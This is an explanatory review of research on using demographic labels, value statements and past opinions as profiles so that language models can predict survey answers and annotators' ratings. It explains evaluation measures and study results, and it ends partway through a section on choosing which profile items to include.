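# Demographic labels and value statements as profiles for language models

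## What a profile contains and how its usefulness is measured

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and its answer to a question depends heavily on the text before the question. If that text describes a person, such as a 47-year-old woman in a small Polish town who cares a lot about equality, the answer tends to move towards what such a person might say. Researchers use this to simulate survey respondents and to predict how different people would rate an offensive comment. Developers use it to tailor an assistant's replies to its user.

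A profile is a text that describes a person through demographic labels or value statements. Conditioning a model on a profile means making its output depend on that profile. Persona prompting does this through the prompt alone. Another method is to train the model further on examples that pair profiles with the answers real people gave.

Much of the debate in this field is about what to put in the profile. Demographic labels such as age, race, gender and education are easy to get, since nearly every survey collects them. Statements of what a person values take more effort to collect but are more closely related to the opinions being predicted. Comparing the two is hard, partly because many studies put both into the same profile, and partly because "the model got it right" can mean several things.

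### What goes into a profile

Five kinds of content recur in the experiments. The examples here are invented.

| Content | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic label | A statement of group membership | "Age 47, female, 14 years of education" |
| Ideology label | A one-word political identity, which names both a group and a rough set of beliefs | "Conservative" |
| Value statement | The person's own statement of what they hold important or believe to be right | "Caring for nature matters a great deal to me" |
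| Past opinions | Earlier answers or ratings, used to predict new ones | Twelve comments the person has already rated for offensiveness |
| Inferred value profile | A description of someone's values that a model writes from their past opinions | "Tolerates rude language but objects to attacks on religion" |

The last row needs caution because *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) uses "value profile" both for a description that comes from asking the person and for one that a model infers from the person's ratings. A person can correct the first kind if it is wrong. The second is a model's guess at why the person answered as they did, and it may predict well even if the person wouldn't describe themselves that way.

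Most real profiles combine information from more than one row of the table. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, gave models 31 facts about each respondent: country, nine items on social background and living situation, and 21 answers about personal values. The background items include the respondent's feelings about household income and rating of their own health, which are partly opinions. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, call party identification and ideology demographic attributes for brevity, but acknowledge in a footnote that they are political rather than demographic.

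Counting political affiliation as a demographic changes results. Sorensen and colleagues found that demographics added little to their predictions on most datasets, except on a US opinion survey whose "demographics" included political affiliation. A reader who saw only the heading would conclude that age and race predict political opinions well, but the predictive item was political affiliation, which is the closest of these to a political opinion.

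### One person, a group, a population

A language model can use a profile to predict answers at three levels. An individual-level prediction estimates one particular person's answer. A group-level forecast estimates the share of a group, such as Americans over 65, that would choose each option. A population-level forecast estimates these shares for the whole population.

Meeting the first target perfectly would also meet the other two, because correct individual answers would add up to the correct shares for any group. Nobody comes near getting every answer right, and without that, success on one target doesn't guarantee success on the others. Simple arithmetic shows how much results on the three can differ.

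Suppose a survey asks 1,000 people, half of them under 45, whether they support a carbon tax, and 300 of the 500 younger people (60%) and 200 of the 500 older people (40%) say yes. A pollster would call this a clear generational divide, but using age group to predict each person's answer raises accuracy, the share of correct predictions, only from the 50% expected by guessing without any information to 60%. The best rule is to guess each group's majority answer, which is right for 300 people in each group.

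Explained variance, written R², puts the same result less kindly. It measures how much of the spread in people's answers disappears once the predictor is taken into account:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared distances from the overall average)

If support is coded as 1 and opposition as 0, the overall average is 0.5. Every person is 0.5 away from that average, so the total variance is 0.5² = 0.25. The group averages, 0.6 and 0.4, are each 0.1 away from the overall average, so the variance between the groups is 0.1² = 0.01. Age therefore explains 0.01 / 0.25 = 4% of the variance, and the other 96% comes from differences between people in the same age group.

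Suppose the same 1,000 people also say whether protecting the environment should come before economic growth. Half say yes, and 450 of those 500 (90%) support the tax. Of the 500 who say no, only 50 (10%) support it. Guessing each group's majority answer is now correct 90% of the time. The group averages, 0.9 and 0.1, are each 0.4 from the overall average of 0.5, so the variance between the groups is 0.4² = 0.16. The total variance is 0.25, so the value question explains 0.16 / 0.25 = 64% of it.

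For two groups of equal size whose support lies symmetrically around 50%, R² is the square of the gap between them. A 20-point gap (60% versus 40%) gives an R² of 0.04, and an 80-point gap (90% versus 10%) gives 0.64. A group difference large enough to make the news can therefore be nearly useless for predicting one person's view.

Inferring an individual's traits from those of a group is called the ecological fallacy. The sociologist William S. Robinson described the problem in 1950. *When Numbers Mislead Us* (2025) retells his example, in which states with more immigrants had higher average literacy, even though immigrants were on average less literate than non-immigrants. Both can be true if immigrants settle where literacy is already high. The problem matters in practice because, as *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (2026) points out, US voting-rights cases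 routinely use aggregate data to infer how racial groups vote.

Strictly, the ecological fallacy concerns relationships between variables: one that holds at the aggregate level may be weaker or reversed among individuals. A looser version warns against assuming that members of a group share the group's characteristics. *Ecological fallacy and covariates* (2015) dismisses that wording as too vague to be meaningful, but the looser sense is the one that matters for profiles. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) applies the term to annotators, the people who rate texts for training data, and warns that a group's overall ratings may not explain how any one member rates.

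The carbon-tax numbers are invented, and real values do not usually perform like the second question. Suchecki and Florès used all 31 profile items to predict how 14,000 European Social Survey respondents from 28 countries answered 15 attitude questions. The items explained 19.2% of the variance on average, and at most 26.7% on any question. The 21 value items contributed 37.1% of the explained variance, country 32.3%, and the social background items 30.6%. The value items' lead was modest, and there were more than twice as many of them as background items.

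A profile can also reach 64% by including a value statement that nearly repeats the question. Such a statement will predict the answer very well, but we learn little from the result. For example, someone who says the environment should come before growth has already partly answered a question about carbon taxes. When one study reports a better score than another, it therefore matters how closely each study's profiles match its questions.

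### From simulated voters to OpinionQA

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) started much of this work with an experiment in *Out of One, Many*. They took respondents from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, and turned each one's answers into a short first-person backstory. They then gave each backstory to GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020, and measured the probability that it would complete "In 2016, I voted for" with one candidate or the other. They called the result a silicon sample.

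GPT-3's simulated vote shares were close to those of the human respondents. Mitt Romney received 39.1% of the simulated vote in 2012, compared with 40.4% among the respondents. Donald Trump received 43.2% compared with 47.7% in 2016, and 47.2% compared with 41.2% in 2020, an election held after the model's training text ended. For individual respondents, the simulated vote matched the real one in 85%, 87% and 89% of cases, respectively, in the three elections.

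Those figures need a second measure beside them, because agreement is easy when nearly everyone gives the same answer. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. In the carbon-tax example, chance agreement is 50%, so predicting from age gives a kappa of (0.6 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.2, and predicting from the value question gives 0.8. For the 2012 election, Argyle and colleagues report a kappa of 0.69 over the whole sample. Among Black respondents, the match was 97% but kappa was only 0.31, because almost all of them voted for Barack Obama and chance alone would have produced a match of about 96%. Kappa is unreliable at such extremes, as the paper warns, but the 97% match is also weak evidence that the model can tell individual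 voters apart.

Besides race, gender and age, the backstories listed party identification, ideology, interest in politics, church attendance and, where available, feelings about the American flag. When the researchers removed items one or two at a time, predictions held up as long as either party or ideology remained, and party was the better predictor. Predictions matched votes 97% of the time for strong partisans. For independents, whose party label reveals little about their vote, the figure fell to 59%, 62% and 53% in the three elections, not far from chance. So the best-known early success of "demographic" conditioning depended heavily on political identity. The paper says that its results do not imply that a model can simulate a specific individual.

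*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) widened the test from votes to opinions in general. Its dataset, OpinionQA, contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls, on subjects from guns to automation, and the answers of 60 US demographic groups. Here too, "demographic" covers party, ideology and religion as well as age, sex, race and income. The study compared distributions of answers, but later researchers used the individual answers in the same polls to predict single respondents.

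For that it needed a measure that respects the order of the answers. Suppose every human respondent says "a great deal". A model that always gives "a fair amount" is nearly right, and one that always gives "not at all" could hardly be more wrong, yet a measure that only checks for matching options scores both as total failures. Earth mover's distance (also called the 1-Wasserstein distance) treats the two distributions as piles of earth and asks how much must move, and how far, to turn one into the other. With four options numbered 1 to 4, the first model is one step away and the second three. Santurkar and colleagues rescaled this so that 1 means identical distributions:

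alignment = 1 − (earth mover's distance) / (number of options − 1)

The first model scores 1 − 1/3 = 0.67 and the second scores 0. The study averaged these scores over questions.

None of the nine models tested, from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, resembled the US public very closely. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the general population than any model was, and the typical gap between model and public was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. The researchers then used persona prompts to steer the models towards 22 of the groups on 500 contentious questions. They tried three ways of describing each group and kept whichever worked best on each question, which favours the models. Most models improved a little, but the gaps between well-matched and badly matched groups remained.

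Those models are several generations old, but the gap remains in newer ones, at least in survey simulation. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT 5.4 in two modes, and the samples from both still diverged meaningfully from the human samples.

### When one kind of success hides another kind of failure

The earlier carbon-tax rule, which assigns every younger person a yes and every older person a no, is 60% accurate. It correctly produces 500 supporters and 500 opponents overall, but it shows each age group as unanimous when each is actually split 60 to 40. A different rule could give each younger person a yes with 60% probability and each older person a yes with 40%. Both group distributions would then be right on average, but accuracy would fall to 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%. Which rule is better depends on whether the user wants to predict individuals'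 answers or the distribution of answers within each group.

Language models show the same gap between matching a population's answers and predicting an individual's. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, gave four models demographic profiles from the US General Social Survey. When the prompt asked for probabilities, the overall distribution of answers was very close to the human one. But in predicting individuals' answers, the best model only matched the 58.9% accuracy of a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with similar demographics. Without this baseline, 58.9% might have been mistaken for a meaningful result.

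The models also matched groups less well than the population. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variance in real respondents' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% in the models' answers. This measure, which the paper calls eta-squared, is the same between-group share of variance as in the carbon-tax example. *Population Fidelity* (2026) reports that a baseline predicting the survey's overall average for every group matched or beat the models' accuracy in 157 of 164 configurations, so a good accuracy score there mostly reflected closeness to the average.

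Better predictions of individual answers can make the predicted totals less accurate. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, added profile items in stages and measured both kinds of accuracy. In 26% of the steps, one improved while the other got worse. In one case, a Qwen3 model answered a question about immigrants' effect on the country. When it received a quarter of the available items instead of an eighth, its individual accuracy rose, but its share of "quite good" answers went from 35% to 44%, further from the 31% of real respondents who had chosen that option.

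Some of the error in predicting individuals would remain with any model, because people with identical profiles can differ. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) describes two 67-year-old white women with the same profile, one of whom eats 800 kilocalories in a day and the other 2,200. A model can estimate the average for such women without bias, but it cannot tell these two apart. Suchecki and Florès found the same pattern in attitudes. Simulated answers correlated at 0.55 to 0.59 with the estimated average answer for a given profile, but only at 0.26 to 0.28 with the individual person's answer.

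A model can match the human distribution on every question and still produce implausible people, because each person's answers also have to fit together. Kumagae and Kaneko treated each respondent's 100 answers as a single point and measured how far real respondents lay from the nearest simulated one, with 1 meaning as close as another sample of real people. On US data from the World Values Survey, six models scored between 1.20 and 1.28. Drawing each answer independently from the human percentages scored lower, at 1.16. Stronger models and longer answer histories brought some scores near or below 1.16, but none matched a simple statistical model that reproduced both the human percentages and the correlations between pairs of questions.

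## Predicting survey answers from demographics, ideology and past opinions

*Aligning Language Models to User Opinions* (Hwang, Majumder and Tandon, 2023) used the individual answers in the OpinionQA polls for an early direct comparison of labels and past opinions. It tested text-davinci-003, a model in OpenAI's GPT-3 family that newer models superseded long ago, so the scores are a poor guide to what models can do now. The study's design is still worth knowing in detail because several later studies reuse its prompts and have the same gaps.

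### How alike people with the same labels are

Before prompting the model, Hwang and colleagues checked how much people with the same labels agree. The data contain eight demographic labels: region, sex, age, education, race, citizenship, marital status and income. Pairs of respondents with the same demographics had a kappa of around 0.4 to 0.5, which is only moderate agreement. Agreement was higher on guns and family life, and lower on race and on what America will be like in 2050.

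The paper gives no kappa for pairs with different demographics, so it is hard to know how much of that agreement comes from the labels. The labels would be quite informative if such pairs had a kappa of 0.1, but almost useless if their kappa were also 0.4.

The researchers then compared the ideologies of people with similar opinions, counting two people as similar if 70% of their answers matched. On most topics, around 80% of these pairs had different ideologies. This is weak evidence against ideology labels, because pairs picked at random would differ only slightly more often, about 84% of the time, according to figures in the appendix.

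Sharing an ideology made a large difference to agreement on politics and a small one on guns. On political views, 38% of pairs with the same ideology had similar opinions, and the published figures imply about 12% for pairs with different ideologies. On guns, the corresponding figures are 53% and about 43%.

### The prompt and the choice of past opinions

For each of 15 topics, Hwang and colleagues sampled 100 respondents. They set aside 20% of each person's answers on the topic, at most 16, for use in the profile and asked the model to predict the rest. They used only persona prompting. The full prompt had five parts, shown here with the paper's example about guns.

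| Part of the prompt | Content in the example |
|---|---|
| Labels | Age 30–49, income $75,000–$100,000, conservative, Republican, Roman Catholic, and so on |
| Past opinions | A numbered list of sentences, such as one giving sport shooting as the person's main reason for owning a gun |
| Instruction | Use the opinions and labels to pick the answer this person would choose |
| Question | How important is it for gun owners without children at home to take safety courses? |
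| Options | Four choices, from "essential" to "should not be done" |

Dropping the labels, the opinions or both produced the other conditions.

The list of opinions could include all those available or only the most relevant. To find the most relevant, the researchers used embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. In this step, called retrieval, they compared the embedding of the target question with that of each available opinion and kept the closest three, five or eight.

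The paper illustrates the case for opinions with two Asian women who are both political independents. Their labels are identical, so no model could use them to tell the women apart. One thinks violent video games contribute a fair amount to gun violence, and she never visits websites about guns or hunting. The other thinks games contribute "not too much" and sometimes visits such sites. The model had to predict how important each woman thinks it is for gun owners with children at home to keep all their guns unloaded. The first woman's real answer was "essential", and the second's was "important but not essential". Given no profile, the model predicted "important but not essential" for both, and adding their labels did not change its predictions. Once it had their opinions, it predicted both answers correctly.

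### How much the labels add

The main results below each have a margin of about 0.01. Collapsed accuracy is more lenient than an exact match because it merges neighbouring options, so "very likely" and "somewhat likely" count as the same answer.

| Profile | Exact match | Collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| Demographics and ideology | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Top-3 opinions | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Demographics, ideology and all available opinions | 0.51 | 0.69 |
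| Top-8 opinions | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Demographics and top-8 opinions | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Ideology and top-8 opinions | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Demographics, ideology and top-8 opinions | 0.54 | 0.70 |

Labels raised exact-match accuracy by four points when the model had no other information about the person, but by only two when it also had eight of the person's relevant opinions. Adding those eight opinions to the labels raised accuracy by seven points. When the model had the opinions, demographics and ideology each added about one point, no more than the margin of error.

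The choice of opinions mattered more than their number. Three relevant opinions with no labels did as well as every label plus up to 16 unselected opinions. *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (2026) reports that, on OpinionQA, predictions based on summaries of a person's whole answer history were worse than predictions with no personalisation.

Choosing a person's past opinions by how useful they would be for the question works better than choosing them by embedding similarity. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Opinions*, Do, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to rank past opinions this way. Its ranking had almost nothing in common with the similarity ranking, and accuracy rose from 50.2% to 51.0%. The gain was larger for a small Mistral model, from 44.2% to 45.9%.

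Hwang and colleagues' results varied widely by topic. Adding the top eight opinions to the labels raised accuracy from 51% to 63% on guns and from 44% to 57% on views about gender. Accuracy rose only from 51% to 52% on political views, and it fell from 49% to 48% on automation. The small gain on political views makes sense, because the labels included party and ideology and had already raised accuracy there from 41% to 51%.

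### Demographics without politics

The table has no row for demographics alone, and even the prompt that the appendix calls "demographic-only" lists political ideology, party, religion and church attendance. The results therefore don't show how much of the four-point gain from labels over no profile came from age, race and income, and how much came from politics. Argyle and colleagues' experiment with simulated voters gives some reason to suspect that politics produced much of the gain, because predictions there depended heavily on party and ideology.

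Do and colleagues repeated the comparison with ChatGPT on 375 respondents. Accuracy was 46.6% with no profile, 47.2% with labels, 49.2% with eight opinions and 50.2% with both. The four conditions ranked in the same order as before, but every gain was smaller. The labels also included ideology, so this study doesn't show how well demographics alone predict answers.

*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested predictions of answers to 14 questions in a Taiwanese election survey. A simple statistical model trained on five demographic variables was right 47.0% of the time, compared with 46.6% for always guessing the most common answer. The variables added almost nothing even though they included party identification, which isn't strictly demographic and should have made prediction easier. A different statistical model that also had 28 of the person's other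 answers was right 58.3% of the time, though some of the improvement may come from its ability to capture more complicated patterns. The best of three language models, which had the 28 answers but no training on the survey, scored 52.1%.

In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested background facts separately, with much newer models. They used a long-running panel of Dutch households and 34 background variables, such as age, household composition and income. In one task, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of people's answers with no profile and 50.7% with the background variables. It matched 53.1% when the prompt also contained a summary of the person's past answers and the most relevant of those answers. In the other task, the three figures were 44.5%, 44.6% and 45.2%.

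Plain demographics can improve predictions by nearly three points in one task and by almost nothing in the other. Some of the improvement may come from questions that the background variables already partly answer. Jia and colleagues suggest this for questions about family and household, since the model is already given the person's marital status and whether they have children.

A model that has only labels loses accuracy and also produces an unrealistic distribution of answers. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026) built two simulated versions of each of their older European respondents, one from seven demographic facts and one from those facts plus about 175 survey answers. On subjective questions, the demographic versions clustered around the population average. On questions about financial knowledge, they gave fewer wrong answers and fewer "don't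 know" responses than real people do. The fuller profiles reduced both problems but did not remove them.

### Whether the past opinions are too close to the question

Adding past opinions to the labels improved predictions by seven points in Hwang and colleagues' study, but by at most about two and a half points for GPT-5.4 in Jia and colleagues' Dutch study. The studies differ in many ways, but one difference affects how to interpret the larger gain. Jia and colleagues took the past answers and the target questions from different sets of questionnaires. Hwang and colleagues took both from the same poll on the same topic, then used retrieval to pick the opinions closest to the target question.

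That makes the task easier, because the profile already includes the person's views on guns when the next question is about guns. A general value statement, such as "personal freedom matters a great deal to me", is much less related to the question. The experiment shows that people's opinions on a topic help predict their other opinions on that topic. It did not test general value statements, so it cannot show that they would predict answers as well.

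The model may be able to predict an answer without understanding the person, by finding the most similar question in the prompt and repeating its answer. One error that Hwang and colleagues describe looks like this kind of copying. A Black Democrat had said that the phrase "supporter of rights for LGBT people" did not describe them well. The target question asked whether "supporter of the Black Lives Matter movement" described them well. The model correctly predicted yes from the labels alone, but switched to no when the prompt also included the past opinion, apparently repeating the answer to a question with nearly the same wording.

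*LLMs as survey respondents* (Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl, 2026) compares three language models with a copying rule on two surveys, one about automated vehicles and one about light electric vehicles such as e-scooters. The rule combines the question with each possible answer to form a sentence, then picks the answer whose sentence has the embedding closest to that of something the respondent has already said. On automated vehicles, all three models beat the rule regardless of how many of the respondent's answers they had. On light electric vehicles, none of them clearly beat it when only 20% of the answers (about four) were available.

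The automated-vehicle data are public, so the models may have seen them in training. The light-vehicle data are not public, which makes the tie more worrying. But with half the answers available, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT 5.6 Luna also beat the rule on the light-vehicle survey, so copying can explain only part of the success of predicting from past opinions.

Retrieved opinions also do not always produce a large gain. *Beyond Demographics* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied Hwang and colleagues' prompts to US respondents in the World Values Survey. Adding the three most relevant opinions to the demographics and ideology raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.3% to 33.1%. The accuracy of two other models changed by less than a percentage point, and one of them became less accurate. The survey covers a wide range of subjects, so the three opinions may often have not been closely related to the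 question, though the study did not test this explanation.

In *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, Ma and Powell (2025) tested the objection directly. They asked 376 Americans how far they agreed with 64 statements on many subjects, then had GPT-4o predict each answer from eight others. In one condition, the eight were the statements closest in meaning to the target. In the other, they excluded statements similar in meaning and chose the eight whose answers correlated most strongly with answers to the target. For example, people who want the government to prioritise climate change also tend to think more guns are bad for society.

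GPT-4o was right 45.2% of the time with similar statements and 41.9% with dissimilar ones, compared with 29.4% by chance. Its improvement over chance with dissimilar statements was about four-fifths of its improvement with similar ones. Much of the difference comes from the statements, because a statistical model trained on the human answers also did worse with dissimilar statements (45.5%) than with similar ones (49.6%). GPT-4o also did better with dissimilar statements on the 14 targets where the statistical model did.

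This is good evidence that a model can use what a person thinks about one subject to predict what they think about another. But GPT-4o's answers implied far stronger links between attitudes than really exist. Correlations among the real answers ran from −0.65 to 0.76, while many of the model's implied correlations were close to −1 or 1. Ma and Powell also picked the dissimilar statements separately for each target, using the answers of the people whose views the model had to predict. Few real profiles would have this advantage, because someone writing a single profile for questions that nobody has asked yet would have to choose the statements without those answers.

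## How much disagreement a profile can explain

When labels raise a model's accuracy by only a few points, as in Hwang and colleagues' survey experiment, the model may be using them badly, or the labels may have so little to do with the answers that no model could gain much from them. To tell these explanations apart, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, first measured how much of people's disagreement an ordinary regression could explain from a profile, then checked how much of that a prompted model recovered.

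### Separating the annotator from the text

Most of their data are ratings of texts, such as how toxic a comment is or how polite an email is. Ratings differ partly because some texts are ruder than others and partly because some people take offence more easily. A mixed-effects regression estimates the two influences together by treating each rating as a sum:

rating = profile's contribution + level of this text + remainder

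The profile's contribution (the fixed effect) is a set amount for each label, for instance 0.2 points more if the annotator is a woman, and it is the same for every text. The level of the text (the random effect) captures how high everyone tends to rate that text. The variance of the ratings, V, then splits into three parts, which give two versions of R²:

marginal R² = V(profile) / [V(profile) + V(text) + V(remainder)]

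conditional R² = [V(profile) + V(text)] / [V(profile) + V(text) + V(remainder)]

Marginal R² is the share that the profile explains. Subtracting it from conditional R² leaves the text's share.

Hu and Collier fitted this regression to ten annotation datasets. Their "persona variables" include demographic labels and, where a dataset has them, attitudes and habits. The table shows seven of the ten datasets, with votes in the 2012 US presidential election for comparison. The election data has no text to account for, because every voter answers the same question.

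| What people judged | Recorded about them | Profile | Text | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptability of actions (volunteers) | Demographics | 0.5% | 50.8% | 48.7% |
| Politeness of emails | Demographics | 1.4% | 44.0% | 54.6% |
| Social bias in posts | Demographics | 3.1% | 72.7% | 24.2% |
| Toxicity of tweets | Demographics, attitudes | 4.5% | 56.6% | 38.9% |
| Irony in replies | Demographics | 9.1% | 19.8% | 71.1% |
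| Acceptability of actions (paid annotators) | Demographics | 9.7% | 33.5% | 56.8% |
| Toxicity of forum comments | Demographics, attitudes, behaviour | 10.6% | 24.3% | 65.1% |
| Presidential vote, 2012 | Demographics, attitudes, behaviour | 71.9% | – | 28.1% |

Hu and Collier give the range for annotation as 1.4% to 10.6% in their text, but their table also includes 0.5%. The 0.5% figure comes from volunteers in 87 countries, about whom the dataset records little.

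The values in the last column are all large. Hu and Collier suggest that they reflect unrecorded factors such as personality, moral and political beliefs, and experience. Part of each value probably also comes from people rating the same text differently at different times. The regression cannot separate these two sources, so the last column is best read as an upper limit on what richer profiles could add to these regressions.

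The datasets with attitudes don't have much higher profile shares than those with demographics alone, so the comparison doesn't strongly support the case for value statements. The forum comments have the richest profiles and the highest share, but irony and one of the acceptability datasets come close with only demographics. The datasets also differ in too many other ways for the comparison to settle much.

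Hu and Collier made a more useful comparison within one dataset by removing one variable at a time and recording how far R² fell. For the forum comments, R² fell by 2.4 percentage points without race, 1.9 without LGBTQ status and 1.8 without political affiliation. It fell by 1.3 points without the annotator's view of whether toxic comments are a problem, and by the same amount without the importance of religion in their life. The attitude items did no better than the best demographic labels. However, this test understates the contribution of any variable that overlaps with another, because the other still accounts for what they share. The attitude items are also single broad questions, much less detailed than a person's own account of what they value.

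### Whether explained variance is a ceiling

If a regression on a profile explains 5% of the variance, a language model given the same profile may still explain more. Hu and Collier call the regression a weak baseline because it assumes straight-line relationships and ignores combinations of variables. For example, it gives a young conservative the "young" amount plus the "conservative" amount, even if young conservatives differ from both groups.

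The formula also leaves out any interaction between the person and the text, which could matter more. Suppose Catholics and atheists rate the offensiveness of 200 comments from 1 to 5, and half the comments mock Catholics and half mock atheists. Everyone gives a 5 to the comments that mock their own group and a 1 to the rest. Each group's average is 3, so religion explains nothing in the regression, even though anyone who knew a rater's religion and read the comment could predict the rating exactly.

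The low figures for annotation therefore show that few groups are much stricter or more lenient than others overall. Groups could still differ widely over particular texts. A language model reads the text, so in principle it could outperform the regression.

### What lies behind the vote figure

The 71.9% figure for presidential votes comes from a profile that covered attitudes and behaviour as well as demographics, so it is not the share that demographics alone explain. Hu and Collier did not publish a test of how this figure changes when one variable is removed.

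Political information probably accounts for most of the disagreement that the survey profile explained. The profile opens with the person's race in nearly the same words as a template that *Survey Response Generation* (2025) also uses, which is based on Argyle and colleagues' backstories. That template includes church attendance, party and ideology, and Argyle and colleagues' vote predictions depended heavily on the last two.

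Hu and Collier's results for other questions in the same survey show a similar pattern. Their profile explained 66% of the variance in approval of the president's handling of the economy, 61% in how much people blamed the president for poor economic conditions, and only 23% in whether people felt they understood political issues well. It also explained 40% of the variance in how often people pray, which would be surprising if the profile contained only race, age and gender.

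Hu and Collier attribute the high figure for votes to political polarisation, which makes voting more predictable. But polarisation only helps predict a person's vote if we know which side they are on.

### How much prompting recovers

Hu and Collier next gave six large models 600 examples from each of four annotation datasets, once with the annotator's profile and once without. The models included GPT-4 and versions of Llama 2, all now several generations old. The table shows the average changes they report from adding the profile. Average error is how many scale points a prediction is off by, on average, so a negative change is an improvement.

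| Dataset | Profile's share in the sample | Change in R² | Change in average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of tweets | 3% | +0.06 | −0.14 |
| Toxicity of forum comments | 20% | −0.01 | −0.22 |
| Irony in replies | 9% | +0.01 | – |
| Politeness of emails | 3% | −0.02 | −0.05 |

The two measures give different results because Hu and Collier calculated R² by fitting a straight line from the model's predictions to the human ratings. Adding half a point to every prediction would leave that R² unchanged, but it could greatly reduce the average error if the model had been rating everything too low. So on the forum comments, profiles seem mostly to have moved the predictions closer to the usual human level. They did not help the models predict which annotators would rate which comments higher.

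The one sizeable gain in R² comes largely from the base model Llama-2-70b, whose R² on tweets rose from 0.17 to 0.40, although the profile explained only about 3% of the variance. A likely explanation is that the longer prompt helped an untuned model understand the task. GPT-4, the best model overall, had a slightly lower R² with profiles on three of the four datasets, and on the fourth, irony, its R² rose only from 0.03 to 0.05.

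Hu and Collier used the election survey to test what happens when the profile is informative. They took 600 respondents and 21 questions and gave the models two versions of the profile, which made 42 combinations of profile and question. For each combination, they compared the R² of a regression on the profile with the R² of the model's predictions. The models' R² rose roughly linearly with the regression's. Tulu-2-dpo-70b, a version of Llama 2 tuned on preference data, captured 81% of the regression's R².

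That 81% is a share of the variance that the regression explains. If the regression explains 50% of the total variance, a model that captures 81% of that explains about 40% of the total. The figure does not mean that the model answered 81% of questions correctly or explained 81% of people's disagreement, although a sentence in the paper's introduction can be read that way. It also does not hold for every question. In a separate check on the presidential vote, the regression's R² was 0.50 and the same model's was 0.36, or 72% of the regression's.

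The comparison favors the regression in one way and the model in another. Hu and Collier appear to have scored the regression on the same answers they fitted it to, which inflates its score, especially with a small sample and many variables. This may be why the profile's share for forum comments was 10.6% in the full dataset but 20% in the sample of 600. The straight-line fit inflates the model's score by correcting any general tendency to answer too high or too low.

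No model beat the regression on any of the 42 combinations. When the regression's R² was below 0.1, the models' R² often fell to zero, which means they captured none of the weak relationship rather than 81% of it. Most annotation datasets are in that range, and Hu and Collier conclude that persona prompting cannot reliably simulate different perspectives on them. They advise collecting some human answers and running the regression before paying for a large simulation.

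### Large changes without better predictions

A profile can change a model's output a great deal without making it more accurate. Beck, Schuff and colleagues (*Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness*, 2023) tested 17 models on seven annotation datasets, using profiles of gender, race, age, education and political affiliation. In the most extreme case, adding profiles changed more than 80% of a small model's predictions. Across models and datasets, larger changes were not associated with larger improvements.

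Two of the datasets came with the annotators' real profiles. Adding these profiles improved the two best models' accuracy in predicting individual ratings by one to four percentage points. InstructGPT went from 43% to 44% on toxicity and from 34% to 37% on sentiment. Even with profiles, both models were wrong more than half the time.

For the other five datasets, Beck and colleagues had no information about the annotators, so they borrowed profiles from the people in one of the toxicity datasets. Some scores still rose. On a set of news comments, InstructGPT's accuracy in predicting the majority rating went from 76% to 79%, and OPT-IML's went from 58% to 64%. The borrowed profiles contained no information about the people who rated the comments, so the gain may have come from taking a majority vote over several differently worded prompts, or from a general shift in how readily the model called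 something toxic. A higher score after adding labels is therefore weak evidence that the model used them to understand the annotator. A control with shuffled profiles would help show whether it did.

The wording of the prompt matters too. When Beck and colleagues rephrased the instruction without changing its meaning, up to 35% of predictions changed with a profile and up to 24% without one, so much of the instability comes from prompting in general. Hu and Collier, by contrast, report very little variation across five paraphrases and five orderings of the profile.

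These findings conflict less than they appear to, because Beck and colleagues counted changed predictions and Hu and Collier compared overall scores. Many predictions can change without affecting the score if about as many become right as become wrong. When prompts included profiles, rewording changed between 10% and 40% of InstructGPT's predictions on one toxicity dataset, but its F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, varied by only about 0.02. These changes might not matter to a researcher who wants an overall score. They are a bigger problem for an assistant that adapts to one user, who may get a different answer because of how a developer phrased the profile.

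Hu and Collier's scores are also less steady on the vote question, where Llama-2-70b's R² ranged from 0.28 to 0.39 depending on the order of the profile. More recently, *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, by Lutz, Sen and colleagues, compared ways of wording demographic profiles for five open models and 15 groups and found that the wording can significantly affect the results.

### Choosing which facts to include

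If a profile helps only as much as its contents relate to the question, the choice of contents matters a great deal. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) compares six methods for choosing them. It uses 20 target questions from each of four surveys, two from the US and two from Germany. For each target question, each method picked five other survey items, and the respondents' answers to those items became their profiles.

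| Method | How it picks the five items |
|---|---|
| Correlation | Takes the items whose answers correlate most strongly with answers to the target question |
| Feature importance | Trains a random forest, a statistical model made of many decision trees, to predict the target answers and takes the items it relies on most |
| Semantic similarity | Takes the items whose wording is closest in meaning to the target question |
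| Response variation | Takes the items on which respondents disagree most, whatever the target question |
| Set selection | Shows a language model the whole list and asks it for the five most important items |
| Scoring | Asks a language model to score each item's importance from 0 to 100 and takes the top five |

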